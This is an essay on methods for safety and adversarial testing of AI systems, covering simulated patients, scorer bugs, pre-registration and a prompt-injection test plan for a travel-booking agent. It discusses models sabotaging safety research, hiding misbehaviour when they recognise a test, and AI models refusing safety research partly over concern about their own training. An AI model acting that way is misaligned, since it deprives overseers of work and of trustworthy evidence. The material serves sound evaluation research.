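Steenstra and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT with minimal instructions was the safest and the booklet the least safe. But they summed the outcomes over each patient's sessions, so a patient who left early had fewer weeks in which an adverse outcome could occur. The groups that kept the most patients after the first week generally had the most adverse outcomes. After the first session alone, when every group had had equal time, the booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes.

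If everyone who got past the first week had finished the course, the booklet's 489 outcomes would come from 114 sessions, or 4.3 per session. ChatGPT's 217 would come from about 69 sessions, or 3.1 per session. The booklet would still look worse, but its figure would be about a third higher than ChatGPT's instead of more than double. Steenstra and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout over the whole course, but that comparison doesn't account for when patients left. A patient who leaves after week one misses three sessions, two more than a patient who leaves after week three.

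Dropping out is also ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that people with milder drinking problems often stop after one or two sessions, however good the care was.

Testers can record outcomes for all 30 simulated patients, including those who quit treatment, because the program still holds their state and can go on simulating their lives. Doctors running trials often can't follow patients who quit. A simulated death does end the record, and testers should count it as the worst outcome instead of treating the later weeks as missing data.

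### Measuring too early or too late

Patients also filled in a recovery questionnaire covering areas such as substance use, self-care and relationships. In the first-session comparison, the average scores were almost identical in every group, including the harmful agent's (p = 1.00), because patients completed the questionnaire before the conversation began. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as a check that all the groups started from the same point.

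It is a useful check, but a reader who found it in a list of outcomes might conclude that an abusive therapist does no damage to recovery. Scores did change in later questionnaires, rising over the sessions with Gemini and with minimally instructed ChatGPT and falling with the booklet. The harmful agent's patients never completed a second questionnaire, so the study has no measure of recovery for the one agent the researchers knew to be harmful.

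Measuring too late can be just as misleading. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, which tests agents that serve simulated customers. The scoring program finds the correct final state of the database by running a reference solution in it, and doesn't restore the state the agent left. The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it doesn't read the database again. Chen's software read the database after each conversation had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

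The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's rate by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first.

### Positive controls

A positive control is a case that testers know is harmful or defective and include to check that the test can detect such cases. The abusive therapist served this purpose, although Steenstra and colleagues call it a "negative control". Its patients were more likely to drop out, and it scored far below the AI therapists on counselling technique.

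Some of the other measures did less well. On the main questionnaire about the relationship between patient and therapist, only Character.AI scored significantly higher than the abusive agent after one session. The other three AI therapists also scored higher, but those differences could have been due to chance. Finding no difference between two ordinary therapists on that scale would therefore mean little. A shorter, four-question rating separated all four AI therapists from the abusive one, while the count of self-harm crises wrongly favored the abusive agent. Testers therefore have to check a positive control separately on every outcome they plan to use.

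The abusive agent was also an extreme case, telling patients that they were selfish and would never change. A test could detect this and still miss an agent that is merely too agreeable. Adding a milder control, such as an agent that endorses whatever the patient believes, would show whether the measures can detect subtler harm.

Stable results do not replace a control. Steenstra and colleagues checked their sample size by estimating how many patients each measure needed before its confidence interval stopped narrowing. Some counts met this criterion with a single patient, typically because the event never occurred. Even if none of thirty patients had an event, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, by the zero-event calculation in the previous section.

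Scoring programs need controls too. Chen recommends testing the scorer on a run that accomplishes nothing, which must fail, and on the reference solution, which must pass. Scoring the same run twice should also give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged, which the faulty scorer did not do. To test these checks, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in scoring programs. The checks detected all seven kinds, and 54 of the 57 specific versions they could in principle have caught.

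### Comparing simulated patients with psychiatrists

A positive control can show that a test detects obvious harm, but not whether simulated people react as real people would. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026). They trained a small Gemini model to conduct a first psychiatric interview by practising on simulated patients, then compared it with the same model before training.

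In the main comparison, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios, each talking to both versions without knowing which was which. Other psychiatrists graded the transcripts, and a language model also graded them. The researchers then reran the scenarios with simulated patients and the language-model grader.

They expressed the improvement as $d_z$, the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across scenarios. The last column shows how closely the improvement in each scenario tracked the psychiatrists' gradings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

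| Patient | Grader | Improvement ($d_z$) | Correlation with psychiatrists, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 | – |
| Psychiatrist | Language model | 1.48 | 0.40 |
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 | 0.09 |

The trained model did better by all three methods, so the simulation was right about the direction of the effect. But it exaggerated the improvement and barely helped identify the scenarios where the trained model did better. A developer who used the simulated results to decide which kinds of patient the model could handle would be close to guessing.

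Part of the rise in $d_z$ could come from a more consistent grader, since the same average difference gives a larger $d_z$ when there is less variation. But the grader can't be the whole explanation, because replacing psychiatrists with simulated patients raised the average gain from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 even with the grader held constant. The trained model's interviews were also shorter, typically taking 60 turns with a psychiatrist and 16 with a simulated patient, while the untrained model took 8 with either. The two settings used different interfaces, which may account for some of the difference.

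The correlation of 0.09 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.35. Only one psychiatrist graded each transcript, and noisy grades weaken any correlation. But the language model's correlation with those same grades was 0.40 when it read the psychiatrists' own conversations, so noise alone probably doesn't explain a figure so close to zero.

The trained model had practised on this simulator and learned from a grader in the same model family, an advantage that an ordinary system would lack. The gain shrank from 0.270 to 0.165 when a model from another company graded the simulated interviews on a larger set of 127 scenarios. Scores are likely to be inflated whenever a developer has trained a system against the same simulated people who appear in the test.

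Psychiatrists who play patients are an imperfect standard too. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that these psychiatrists may present symptoms in a tidy, textbook way that real patients don't. Comparing a simulation with them shows how far it departs from experts' acting, but not how much that acting differs from the behavior of people in distress.

### Harm by omission

Most of the judges described so far look for harmful things a system said or did. A psychiatric interviewer can also fail a patient by never asking the question that would reveal a crisis. Schmidgall and colleagues note that an output filter can block a dangerous prescription but has nothing to block when the model fails to ask a necessary question.

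They wrote 256 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, some with patients who hide an emergency behind ordinary complaints.

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a treatment that was unsafe for this patient | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed a warning sign of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Failed to send a patient in crisis to urgent care | 30.5% | 12.9% |

After training, the model made almost no unsafe recommendations but still failed to escalate in 33 of the 256 scenarios. Testers who counted only harmful text would have thought the system nearly safe.

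To measure an omission, testers need a list of what the system should have done. Simulations suit this because the testers write the hidden facts themselves. In logs of real conversations, a patient who concealed a crisis may look the same as a patient who had none.

A longer checklist gives a model more chances to miss an item. In the ordinary interviews, where the checklists had 7 to 12 items, the trained model left out at least one critical question 60.6% of the time. With ten items and independent omissions, a model that missed each item only 9% of the time would produce about the same figure. The share of required questions asked would be easier to interpret, though it would give a forgotten question about suicide the same weight as one about sleep.

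An agent could also avoid every omission of this kind by sending all its patients to the emergency room. Testers therefore need to include scenarios without a crisis and count needless escalations, just as a jailbreak test needs to include harmless requests.

### When a null result is believable

Simulations can also reveal answers. Some benchmarks for diagnostic agents let the agent order laboratory tests and have a simulator generate any result missing from the patient's record. The simulator is usually given the final diagnosis, so the results it generates might hint at it. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) looked for such hints using records of 27,489 emergency admissions. They trained judges to identify the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then applied the judges to simulated results. Giving the simulator the diagnosis raised the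 judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

A weak judge would have produced the same null result, but the researchers show that their judges detected other effects in the same kind of data. Simulated results were slightly more revealing when the simulator had read the patient's full history instead of only the patient's sex and main complaint. The judges also detected that general-purpose chat models preserved much less of the diagnostic information in real results than a simulator trained on hospital data did. These findings work like positive controls. They make a large leak unlikely, although the researchers accept that a stronger judge might find a small one. The audit also covered only laboratory panels, and a written scan report has more room for a hint.

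Another null result in the same study is much weaker. A diagnostic agent was right 19.3% of the time whether or not its simulator had access to the diagnosis and history. But the agent was right 19.6% of the time without laboratory results and 20.7% with real ones. It barely used the results, so a leak could hardly have changed its score. Zhu, Li and Mao call this test inconclusive. They then looked at 175 cases with conditions that blood and urine tests can usually diagnose. On these cases, a larger agent did use the results and scored 4 points higher when the simulator had the full record. Because they chose the cases after the main test, the difference is only a reason to investigate further.

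Average probability can miss a difference in how often classifiers rank the correct answer first. In one study, researchers planned to compare two text classifiers by the average probability each gave to the correct diagnosis. One read only the patient's main complaint, and the other read a benchmark-style summary of the case. The averages were almost equal, but the correct diagnosis ranked first in 35.7% of cases with the complaint alone and 49.1% with the summary. A classifier that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 35% may rank it first or second, depending on how it spreads the other 65%. The researchers followed their plan, reported that the test did not support their hypothesis, and presented the 13.4-point gain as a secondary result.

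Benchmark writers produce the case summaries from hospital notes that doctors completed after they knew the diagnosis. The study's main finding was that four language models identified 39.7% of diagnoses from these summaries, but only 25.4% from information recorded on arrival. The gap is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because arrival records also leave out questions that a doctor at the bedside would have asked. Six agents that could order tests also scored higher with the summaries, but their ranking hardly changed. The simulated setting in the psychiatric study likewise preserved the systems' ranking better than their scores.

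The direction of an effect may not carry over from one simulated setting to another. Chen varied the language of the simulated customer and of the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and error messages. Changing the customer's language made no clear difference to the overall success rate, but it changed one agent's breakdown rate by a factor of two to ten. Translating the agent's instructions and other text was associated with fewer breakdowns. But in a second set of tasks, the language effect reversed. Pooling the two sets could have produced a null result even though language mattered in both.

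### A sabotage test that found no sabotage

Null results are hardest to interpret in tests of whether a model would deliberately misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute placed models in the role of a coding assistant inside an AI company and asked them to help with safety research, including work to adjust the behaviour of future models. A model acting to protect itself or its successors could weaken a safeguard, hide a bug in a monitoring tool or corrupt training data. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused the work.

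The result is reasonable evidence that these models do not readily sabotage safety research in situations like those tested. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, how much freedom the model had and whether a new model was going to replace it. The result is weaker evidence about a model that would sabotage work only when confident of success. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges that a sophisticated model might behave this way and that these tests might not catch it. Running the same scenarios on a model secretly instructed to sabotage the work would be a natural positive control, and would show how much subtle sabotage the reviewers miss.

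### Can the model tell that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If that recognition makes the model behave better, a clean result is less reliable. AISI separated two sources of awareness, the environment and the task. Its researchers took summaries of real jobs that their colleagues had given to Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran them in the simulated company. Models could not reliably tell these runs from the originals, so the simulated environment was fairly convincing. But when asked directly, they could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, so something about the tasks revealed that they were tests.

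In that comparison, the sabotage scenarios were tests and also concerned sensitive safety research, while the real jobs were harmless everyday work. The models may partly have been recognising the subject, not just the test. Comparing the scenarios with real safety research of the same kind would separate the two.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think of it unprompted, and neither proves that the model changed its behaviour. The pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but a model may notice a test without writing that down. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave better, and it might misbehave more if it takes the scenario for a game.

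A simple calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of the test runs and always behaves well in those, and commits sabotage at rate $r$ in the rest. The expected rate in the test is then

$$(1-a)\,r.$$

If a model commits no sabotage in 300 simulated runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its sabotage rate is about 1%. But if it recognised 90% of the runs as simulations, only 30 show how it acts when it believes the work is real, and the upper limit on its sabotage rate under that belief is nearly 10%. If it recognised all of them, the test provides no evidence about that rate. Nobody knows what share of runs these models recognise, and the share they can identify when asked may be much higher than the share they would recognise unprompted.

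Testers can reduce the problem by building scenarios from real work, as AISI did for its comparison. They can also make some scenarios more obviously artificial than others and see whether behaviour changes. If sabotage were equally rare in both kinds, awareness would be a less likely explanation for the null result, although a model that recognised every version as a test would produce the same pattern.

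### How to count refusals

A refusal is neither sabotage nor a pass. The model declines openly, and the researchers can give the work to somebody else, but the model hasn't shown how it would behave while doing the task. Souly and colleagues list reasons for refusal that include concern about the direction of the research and about the model's involvement in its own training, so refusals may be concentrated in the tasks where a model would have a motive for sabotage.

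Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and completes the other 40 honestly. Counting all 100 tasks gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of sabotage per request, which is the relevant figure for a company that will accept the refusals. Counting only the 40 completed tasks gives an upper limit of 7.2% on the rate when the model does the work. This figure is more relevant if the company plans to reword its requests until the model complies, or to train the refusals away. That limit may still be too low, because the model may have accepted the tasks it was least likely to sabotage.

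Testers should therefore report separate counts of refusals, completed work, sabotage, and suspicious runs that reviewers could not confirm. Publishing the sabotage rate with both denominators would show readers how much the rate depends on the denominator, much as METR published results for its three ways of scoring cheating.

The refusal rate matters in its own right, because a model that openly declines much of the safety research it receives could slow that research down. Testers can check whether the model is refusing because the tasks involve safety research by giving it similar programming tasks that don't. If it refuses both kinds equally often, it is probably just cautious about changes of that size. Testers can also reword the refused tasks and run them again to get some evidence about the cases the original test left out.

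## How should primary and secondary outcomes be chosen and reported?

A team that chooses a denominator after seeing the refusals can pick the one that makes its model look safer. It has similar freedom over the judge, the number of attempts per goal and the treatment of runs that went wrong. Writing these choices down before the test removes most of that freedom, as long as outsiders can check what the team wrote and when.

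The available guidance covers related kinds of study, not adversarial tests. The most mature is the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, which replaced the 2010 version and lists the 30 items that a report of a randomised medical trial should include at a minimum. CAISI's draft guidance on automated AI benchmarks has three parts, which cover setting objectives, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It is also a draft, and its comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

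### A plan for a booking agent

Suppose a company has built an agent that books travel and can pay with the customer's card. The agent reads hotel pages and emails, some of which contain instructions that an attacker has planted. The table lists, in order, the decisions its testers need to make.

| Decision | Booking agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers who plant instructions will rarely get the agent to act for them |
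| Harm | The agent pays the attacker or sends out a customer's private details |
| Estimand | The share of attackers' goals, of the kinds in a written specification, that an attacker would reach at least once in ten attempts |
| Primary outcome | The share of 299 goals, drawn from that specification, that testers reach at least once in ten attempts |
| Secondary outcomes | Partial progress, correct ordinary bookings, and needless refusals |
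| Judge | A language model reads every attempt, and people check each one it flags |
| Margin and sample size | A 95% upper limit below 1%, which takes at least 299 goals |
| Ambiguous cases | Two people review each one, and it counts as a success if they disagree |

Each decision limits the ones below it, so a team that starts with the judge may end up measuring whatever the judge can score. NAAIMES warns that automated scoring creates this kind of pressure, and recommends treating the choice to automate as a separate step in the design. For example, a program could easily count the replies that contain a card number, but it would miss attacks that don't need the number, such as persuading the agent to pay for a hotel room that doesn't exist.

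NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider confidence intervals because they also depend on which questions the testers happened to include, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population. The company's claim is about the wider population of goals, so the testers must draw the 299 goals at random from the specification instead of choosing the ones they find interesting.

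### When a run goes off course

Medical researchers can define an estimand using ICH E9(R1), a guideline that drug regulators and manufacturers agreed in 2019. The definition has five parts: the treatments to compare, the patients, the variable to measure in each patient, the way to summarise that variable across patients, and the handling of intercurrent events. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and changes what the measurement means, as when a patient stops taking the drug.

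Adversarial tests have intercurrent events too, such as a model cheating. METR's three ways of scoring a model that cheats resemble three of the guideline's strategies. Counting the run as a failure makes the cheating part of the outcome. Counting it as a success disregards the cheating. Discarding the run crudely estimates what would have happened without the cheating.

For the booking agent, the testers can foresee several such events. The agent might ask the customer to approve the attacker's payment, and the testers could count this as a success if the request hides who will receive the money. If a hotel site crashes, they could repeat the attempt once. If the company updates the model halfway through, they could restart the test. Other rules would also be reasonable, but each of these is easy to agree on before anybody knows how it will affect the result.

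### Testing many outcomes

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of detecting an effect that isn't there. If a team runs ten independent tests on a fix that does nothing, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

The simplest correction for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Ten tests at 0.5% each have a combined false-positive chance of just under 5%. The Holm method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

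Ordered testing does not require the team to divide the 5% significance level among its hypotheses. The team ranks the hypotheses in advance, tests each at 5% in that order and makes no further claims after the first result that is not significant. It can make a false claim only if it gets a false positive on the highest-ranked hypothesis with no real effect, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

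Suppose a team tests whether a fix reduced fraudulent payments, data leaks and unwanted calendar changes, ranked in that order, and gets p-values of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.001. Under Bonferroni, it can claim only the reduction in calendar changes. Under ordered testing, it can claim only the reduction in payments, because the failure on leaks stops the sequence. Under Holm, it can claim the reductions in both payments and calendar changes. The plan also needs to name the method, because a team that picks one after seeing the p-values can choose which reductions to claim.

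Sometimes it isn't necessary to correct for multiple tests. If the company will release the agent only when it passes all ten tests, one lucky pass can't get an unsafe agent released. However, good systems will often fail under this rule. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has a 35% chance of passing them all. Confirmed harms don't need a correction either. If reviewers verify that the agent emailed a customer's passport to an attacker, the number of other outcomes the team measured doesn't change that finding.

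### Combining outcomes

A composite outcome combines several events into one, such as "the agent made a fraudulent payment, leaked private data or changed the calendar". It requires one statistical test instead of several, and a change is easier to detect because the combined event is more common than any of its parts.

The most frequent part of a composite outcome can easily dominate the result, though. Suppose 1,000 attacks cause 50 unwanted calendar changes and 5 passport leaks, and after a fix they cause 20 calendar changes and 10 leaks. If no attack causes both, the composite falls from 55 events to 30, even though passport leaks, the more serious harm, have doubled. A composite works best when its parts are about equally serious, and testers should publish the count for each part alongside it.

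Gringras examined whether the scores from his four safety benchmarks could be combined into a single measure of model safety. He estimated the composite's reliability at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. He concluded that this does not support basing release decisions on one composite score. The interval is so wide that the composite could be nearly useless or quite reliable, and a study of six models was unlikely to show which.

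### Outcome switching

Outcome switching means replacing the planned outcome with another after seeing the results. A team could measure ten outcomes, find that one improved by chance and present it as the one it had planned to test. Readers would think the risk of a false positive was 5% when it was up to 40%.

In medicine, the *CONSORT 2010 Statement* added an item on changes to outcomes because studies had found that authors often ignored outcomes specified in their protocols and analysed unplanned ones. *Writing up your clinical trial report for a scientific journal* reports that the COMPare project checked every trial in the top five medical journals from October 2015 to January 2016 and still found a lot of inconsistency in how they reported outcomes. Telling authors to disclose changes was evidently not enough, even at these journals. The guide recommends copying the outcomes word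 for word from the protocol into the report, which also makes it easier for others to compare the two.

In AI tests, the scoring rule for an outcome can change while the outcome's name stays the same. Gringras measured the refusal rate by having a language model judge refusals. If he had used a keyword search instead, he would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

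Pre-registration can fix the rule in advance, but Gringras calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. He also listed 29 analytic choices open to a researcher in his position and, for an exploratory analysis, defined 384 combinations of options for nine of them. Such an analysis shows how many reasonable combinations lead to the same conclusion. It doesn't replace a primary outcome, because a researcher can still decide which choices to vary.

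Changing a planned outcome can be legitimate. In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues did not know who was in which group when they lowered a success threshold that their materials had made unrealistic. The report should give the original outcome, the new one, the reason for the change and what the team knew when it made the change.

### Publishing the endpoints that failed

A router sends each request to a cheap or an expensive language model based on the request's content. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) studied whether a log of these choices reveals sensitive topics even when nobody stores the text. The paper lists all 14 primary and co-primary endpoints, including the unsuccessful ones, with the date Chen fixed each one.

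| Result | Number of endpoints |
|---|---|
| Met | 5 |
| Partly met | 1 |
| Not met | 5 |
| Impossible to determine | 1 |
| Still pending | 2 |

One question was whether 20 routing decisions could separate people who often ask about medical topics from people who never do. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen frequent asker scores higher than a randomly chosen non-asker, where 0.5 is guessing. Chen set a target of 0.75. The first study had too few frequent askers to give an answer. The second reached 0.7515, just above the target, although a version with different labels gave 0.743. The third, with new labels, reached 0.707. Someone who saw only the 0.7515 would think the attack had met its target, but the three studies together suggest that it falls somewhat short.

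Chen also made the main conclusions conditional on the judge's performance. At least 85% of the requests that a judge labelled as medical had to actually be medical. The figure was 75% on one dataset and 70% on the other, so Chen downgraded the medical results to exploratory. (The 70% figure is itself uncertain because an AI assistant supplied the reference labels.) If a team doesn't fix the consequence in advance and then finds that its judge is poor, it may be tempted to mention the problem as a limitation and keep its main conclusions.

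Pre-registration did not prevent every problem. Chen planned to confirm some findings on requests not used during exploration, but 61% of the new harassment requests repeated an earlier prompt. Excluding the repeats from the harassment and self-harm requests reduced the gaps in how often they reached the expensive model from 32 and 24 percentage points to about 19 for both. The gaps remained, but the planned figures overstated them. Chen also stored the protocols in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the dates. In addition, Chen settled several later plans after seeing earlier results from the same data.

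A public registry would solve the problem of dates. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* requires authors to give the registry's name, the trial's number and the registration date, and to say where readers can find the protocol, the analysis plan, the data and the code. It also requires them to label analyses they added later, and to give both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. These requirements would transfer easily to adversarial tests. For example, readers who are told that a fix "halves successful attacks" should also know if the rate fell only from 0.2% to 0.1%.

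### Registering a test for an unreleased model

Pre-registration works in medicine because the patients' results don't exist when the plan is registered. With a released language model, anyone can privately try different prompts until one gives the desired result, then register that prompt as the plan. To prevent this, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests that researchers develop their method on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model that comes out.

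The researchers tested the idea on two tasks in which the true effect was zero. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models read food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on models from four companies, and recorded a false effect if a combination led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or to choose the later day at least 53% of the time.

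A combination that produced a false effect on one model usually did not produce one on the next. The effect disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol by registering the experiment in March 2026 and running it on Grok 4.20, which came out six days after they registered. Six of the seven combinations that had produced false effects on the previous model did not produce them on Grok 4.20.

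For comparison, about 24% of all usable combinations of model and settings in the diary task crossed the 53% threshold. Settings that crossed it on one model also crossed it on the next model 27% of the time, so crossing it once barely predicted crossing it again. Most of the false effects were probably luck, and testing the same model on new diaries might also have removed many of them. The review task is better evidence that some settings push several models in the same direction, because 26% of its false effects carried over, compared with a base rate of about 12%.

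The protocol therefore protects against chance results, but less well against a prompt that biases most models. It also seemed to preserve real effects. When Thomas and colleagues added true differences to the diary data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

For safety testers, the eligibility rule would take the most work. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families, setting limits on price or ability, and stating how many unusable answers rule a model out. Their plan excluded any model with more than 50% invalid outputs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave no usable results on the diary task. Without such a rule, a team could drop an inconvenient model and blame its formatting. Testers can't use this method to answer a question about a model that is already available, so they would need new goals instead.

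### The booking agent in numbers

The plan's 1% limit assumes that the 299 goals are independent. The testers try each goal up to ten times, so they make 2,990 attempts if none succeeds.

Requiring zero successes is strict. The table shows the chance that agents of different quality would pass, assuming a perfect judge.

| True share of goals an attacker could reach in ten attempts | Chance of no successes on 299 goals |
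|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |

An agent whose true rate is half the maximum acceptable rate would fail more than three times out of four. If the company expects a true rate of about 0.1%, it could use 473 goals and allow one success. The upper limit would still be below 1%, and the agent's chance of passing would rise from 74% to 92%.

With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per attempt, the judge would raise about 15 false alarms in 2,990 attempts. These would usually involve different goals, so an agent that never obeyed an attacker would appear to obey on nearly 5% of goals. People therefore have to read every flagged attempt, which takes little time when there are only 15.

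Checking flags doesn't recover the successes that the judge missed. If the judge catches 65% of the goals that the attacker reached, a result of zero limits the rate of detected successes to 1%, but the true success rate only to 1% / 0.65, or about 1.5%. The team would have missed its 1% margin even though it found no successful attacks. To avoid this, the team should measure the judge's detection rate before settling the sample size. At a detection rate of 65%, it would need 460 goals.

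Using a more sensitive judge may take less work. Suppose the team lowers the judge's threshold so that it catches 90% of successful goals and wrongly flags 2% of attempts. People would have to read about 60 attempts instead of 15, and the upper limit for 299 goals would fall from 1.5% to 1.1%. When people check every flag, false alarms only take up their time, so it makes sense to accept more of them to reduce misses.

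The testers can estimate the detection rate with a positive control. They remove the agent's defences, tell it to follow any instructions it finds and attack it on 50 separate goals. People then read every run. If they find that the attacker reached 40 goals and the judge caught 26 of those successes, the estimated detection rate is 65%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as 51%, which would put the limit on successful attacks at about 2%. The weakened agent may also obey more blatantly than the real one would, in which case even 65% would be too high. The plan should also set a minimum for the control. For example, if the attacker reaches fewer than 25 of the 50 goals, the attacks are too weak and the main test shouldn't go ahead.

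Each secondary outcome has a stated purpose.

| Secondary outcome | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Furthest step towards the attacker's goal | Separates an agent that ignored the instructions from one that followed them and failed |
| Correct bookings on ordinary requests | Reveals a defence that makes the agent less useful |
| Refusals and unnecessary questions on ordinary requests | Helps explain any loss of usefulness |

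For ordinary bookings, the company might accept a drop of up to five percentage points in the completion rate compared with the version without the new defence. If both versions really complete 90% of requests, the team needs about 450 bookings per version for an 80% chance of showing that the drop is smaller than five points. The company will release the agent only if it passes on both attacks and bookings, so the 5% significance level needs no correction for testing two outcomes. The other two secondary outcomes only help explain the results, so they need no test.

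Ambiguous cases can change the result. Suppose the attacks produce no clear successes, but in one case two reviewers disagree about whether the agent understood that a payment was fraudulent. Counting that case as a success raises the upper limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, before any allowance for missed successes. The agent then fails under the plan, but the report should also give the result without that case counted as a success. The company can then argue publicly that the failure was marginal, but it can't reclassify the case without disclosing the change.

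### Objections to fixing outcomes in advance

A plan can only include failures that somebody thought of. Testers who spend all their time on 299 registered goals may never notice that a user can get the booking agent to cancel other people's reservations. Chen's study, for example, tested a defence that adjusted each user's log so that the two models received equal numbers of requests. The standard attack on the log then did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.53. But the defence left every odd-numbered decision unchanged, and a new attack that used only those decisions reached 0.73. Chen added this attack after the original studies, so a report limited to the registered endpoints would have left it out.

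Testers can deal with this by reserving part of their time for an exploratory arm, in which they attack the agent however they like. They report the findings as examples rather than rates and leave them out of the count of 299 goals. A serious finding can still stop the release, and the team can turn it into a registered goal for the next round. Keeping the two arms separate lets testers follow up on surprises without changing what the primary outcome means.

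Another objection is that developers can train against a published measure, as they can against any fixed list of attacks. NAAIMES recommends keeping test questions or answers private for this reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new government programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

The company could publish its specification and scoring rules but keep the goals secret. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the list of goals, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered them, and release the list once it is no longer in use. A small public set would still help, because if the agent improves on the public goals but not on the hidden ones, the developers have probably trained it to pass the test. Developers learn something from every result, so testers need to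 replace some of the hidden goals each round. One drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the goals are realistic until the company releases the list.

Models may also change faster than researchers can write a protocol. Frequent releases help researchers who register a study before the model it will test is released, because the wait is usually short. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model from any of the four companies. A team interested in only one of the companies would wait longer.

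Detailed logs keep older results usable when the measures improve. For the booking agent, the team should store every planted instruction, message, tool call and payment, together with the exact versions of the agent and the judge. If a better judge appears later, the team can use it to score both the old agent's logs and the new agent's, instead of comparing rates from two judges. The original judge's result remains the primary outcome of the original test. However, logs can't show what an attacker would have tried next if an old attack had failed, so a new agent still needs to be tested with new attacks.
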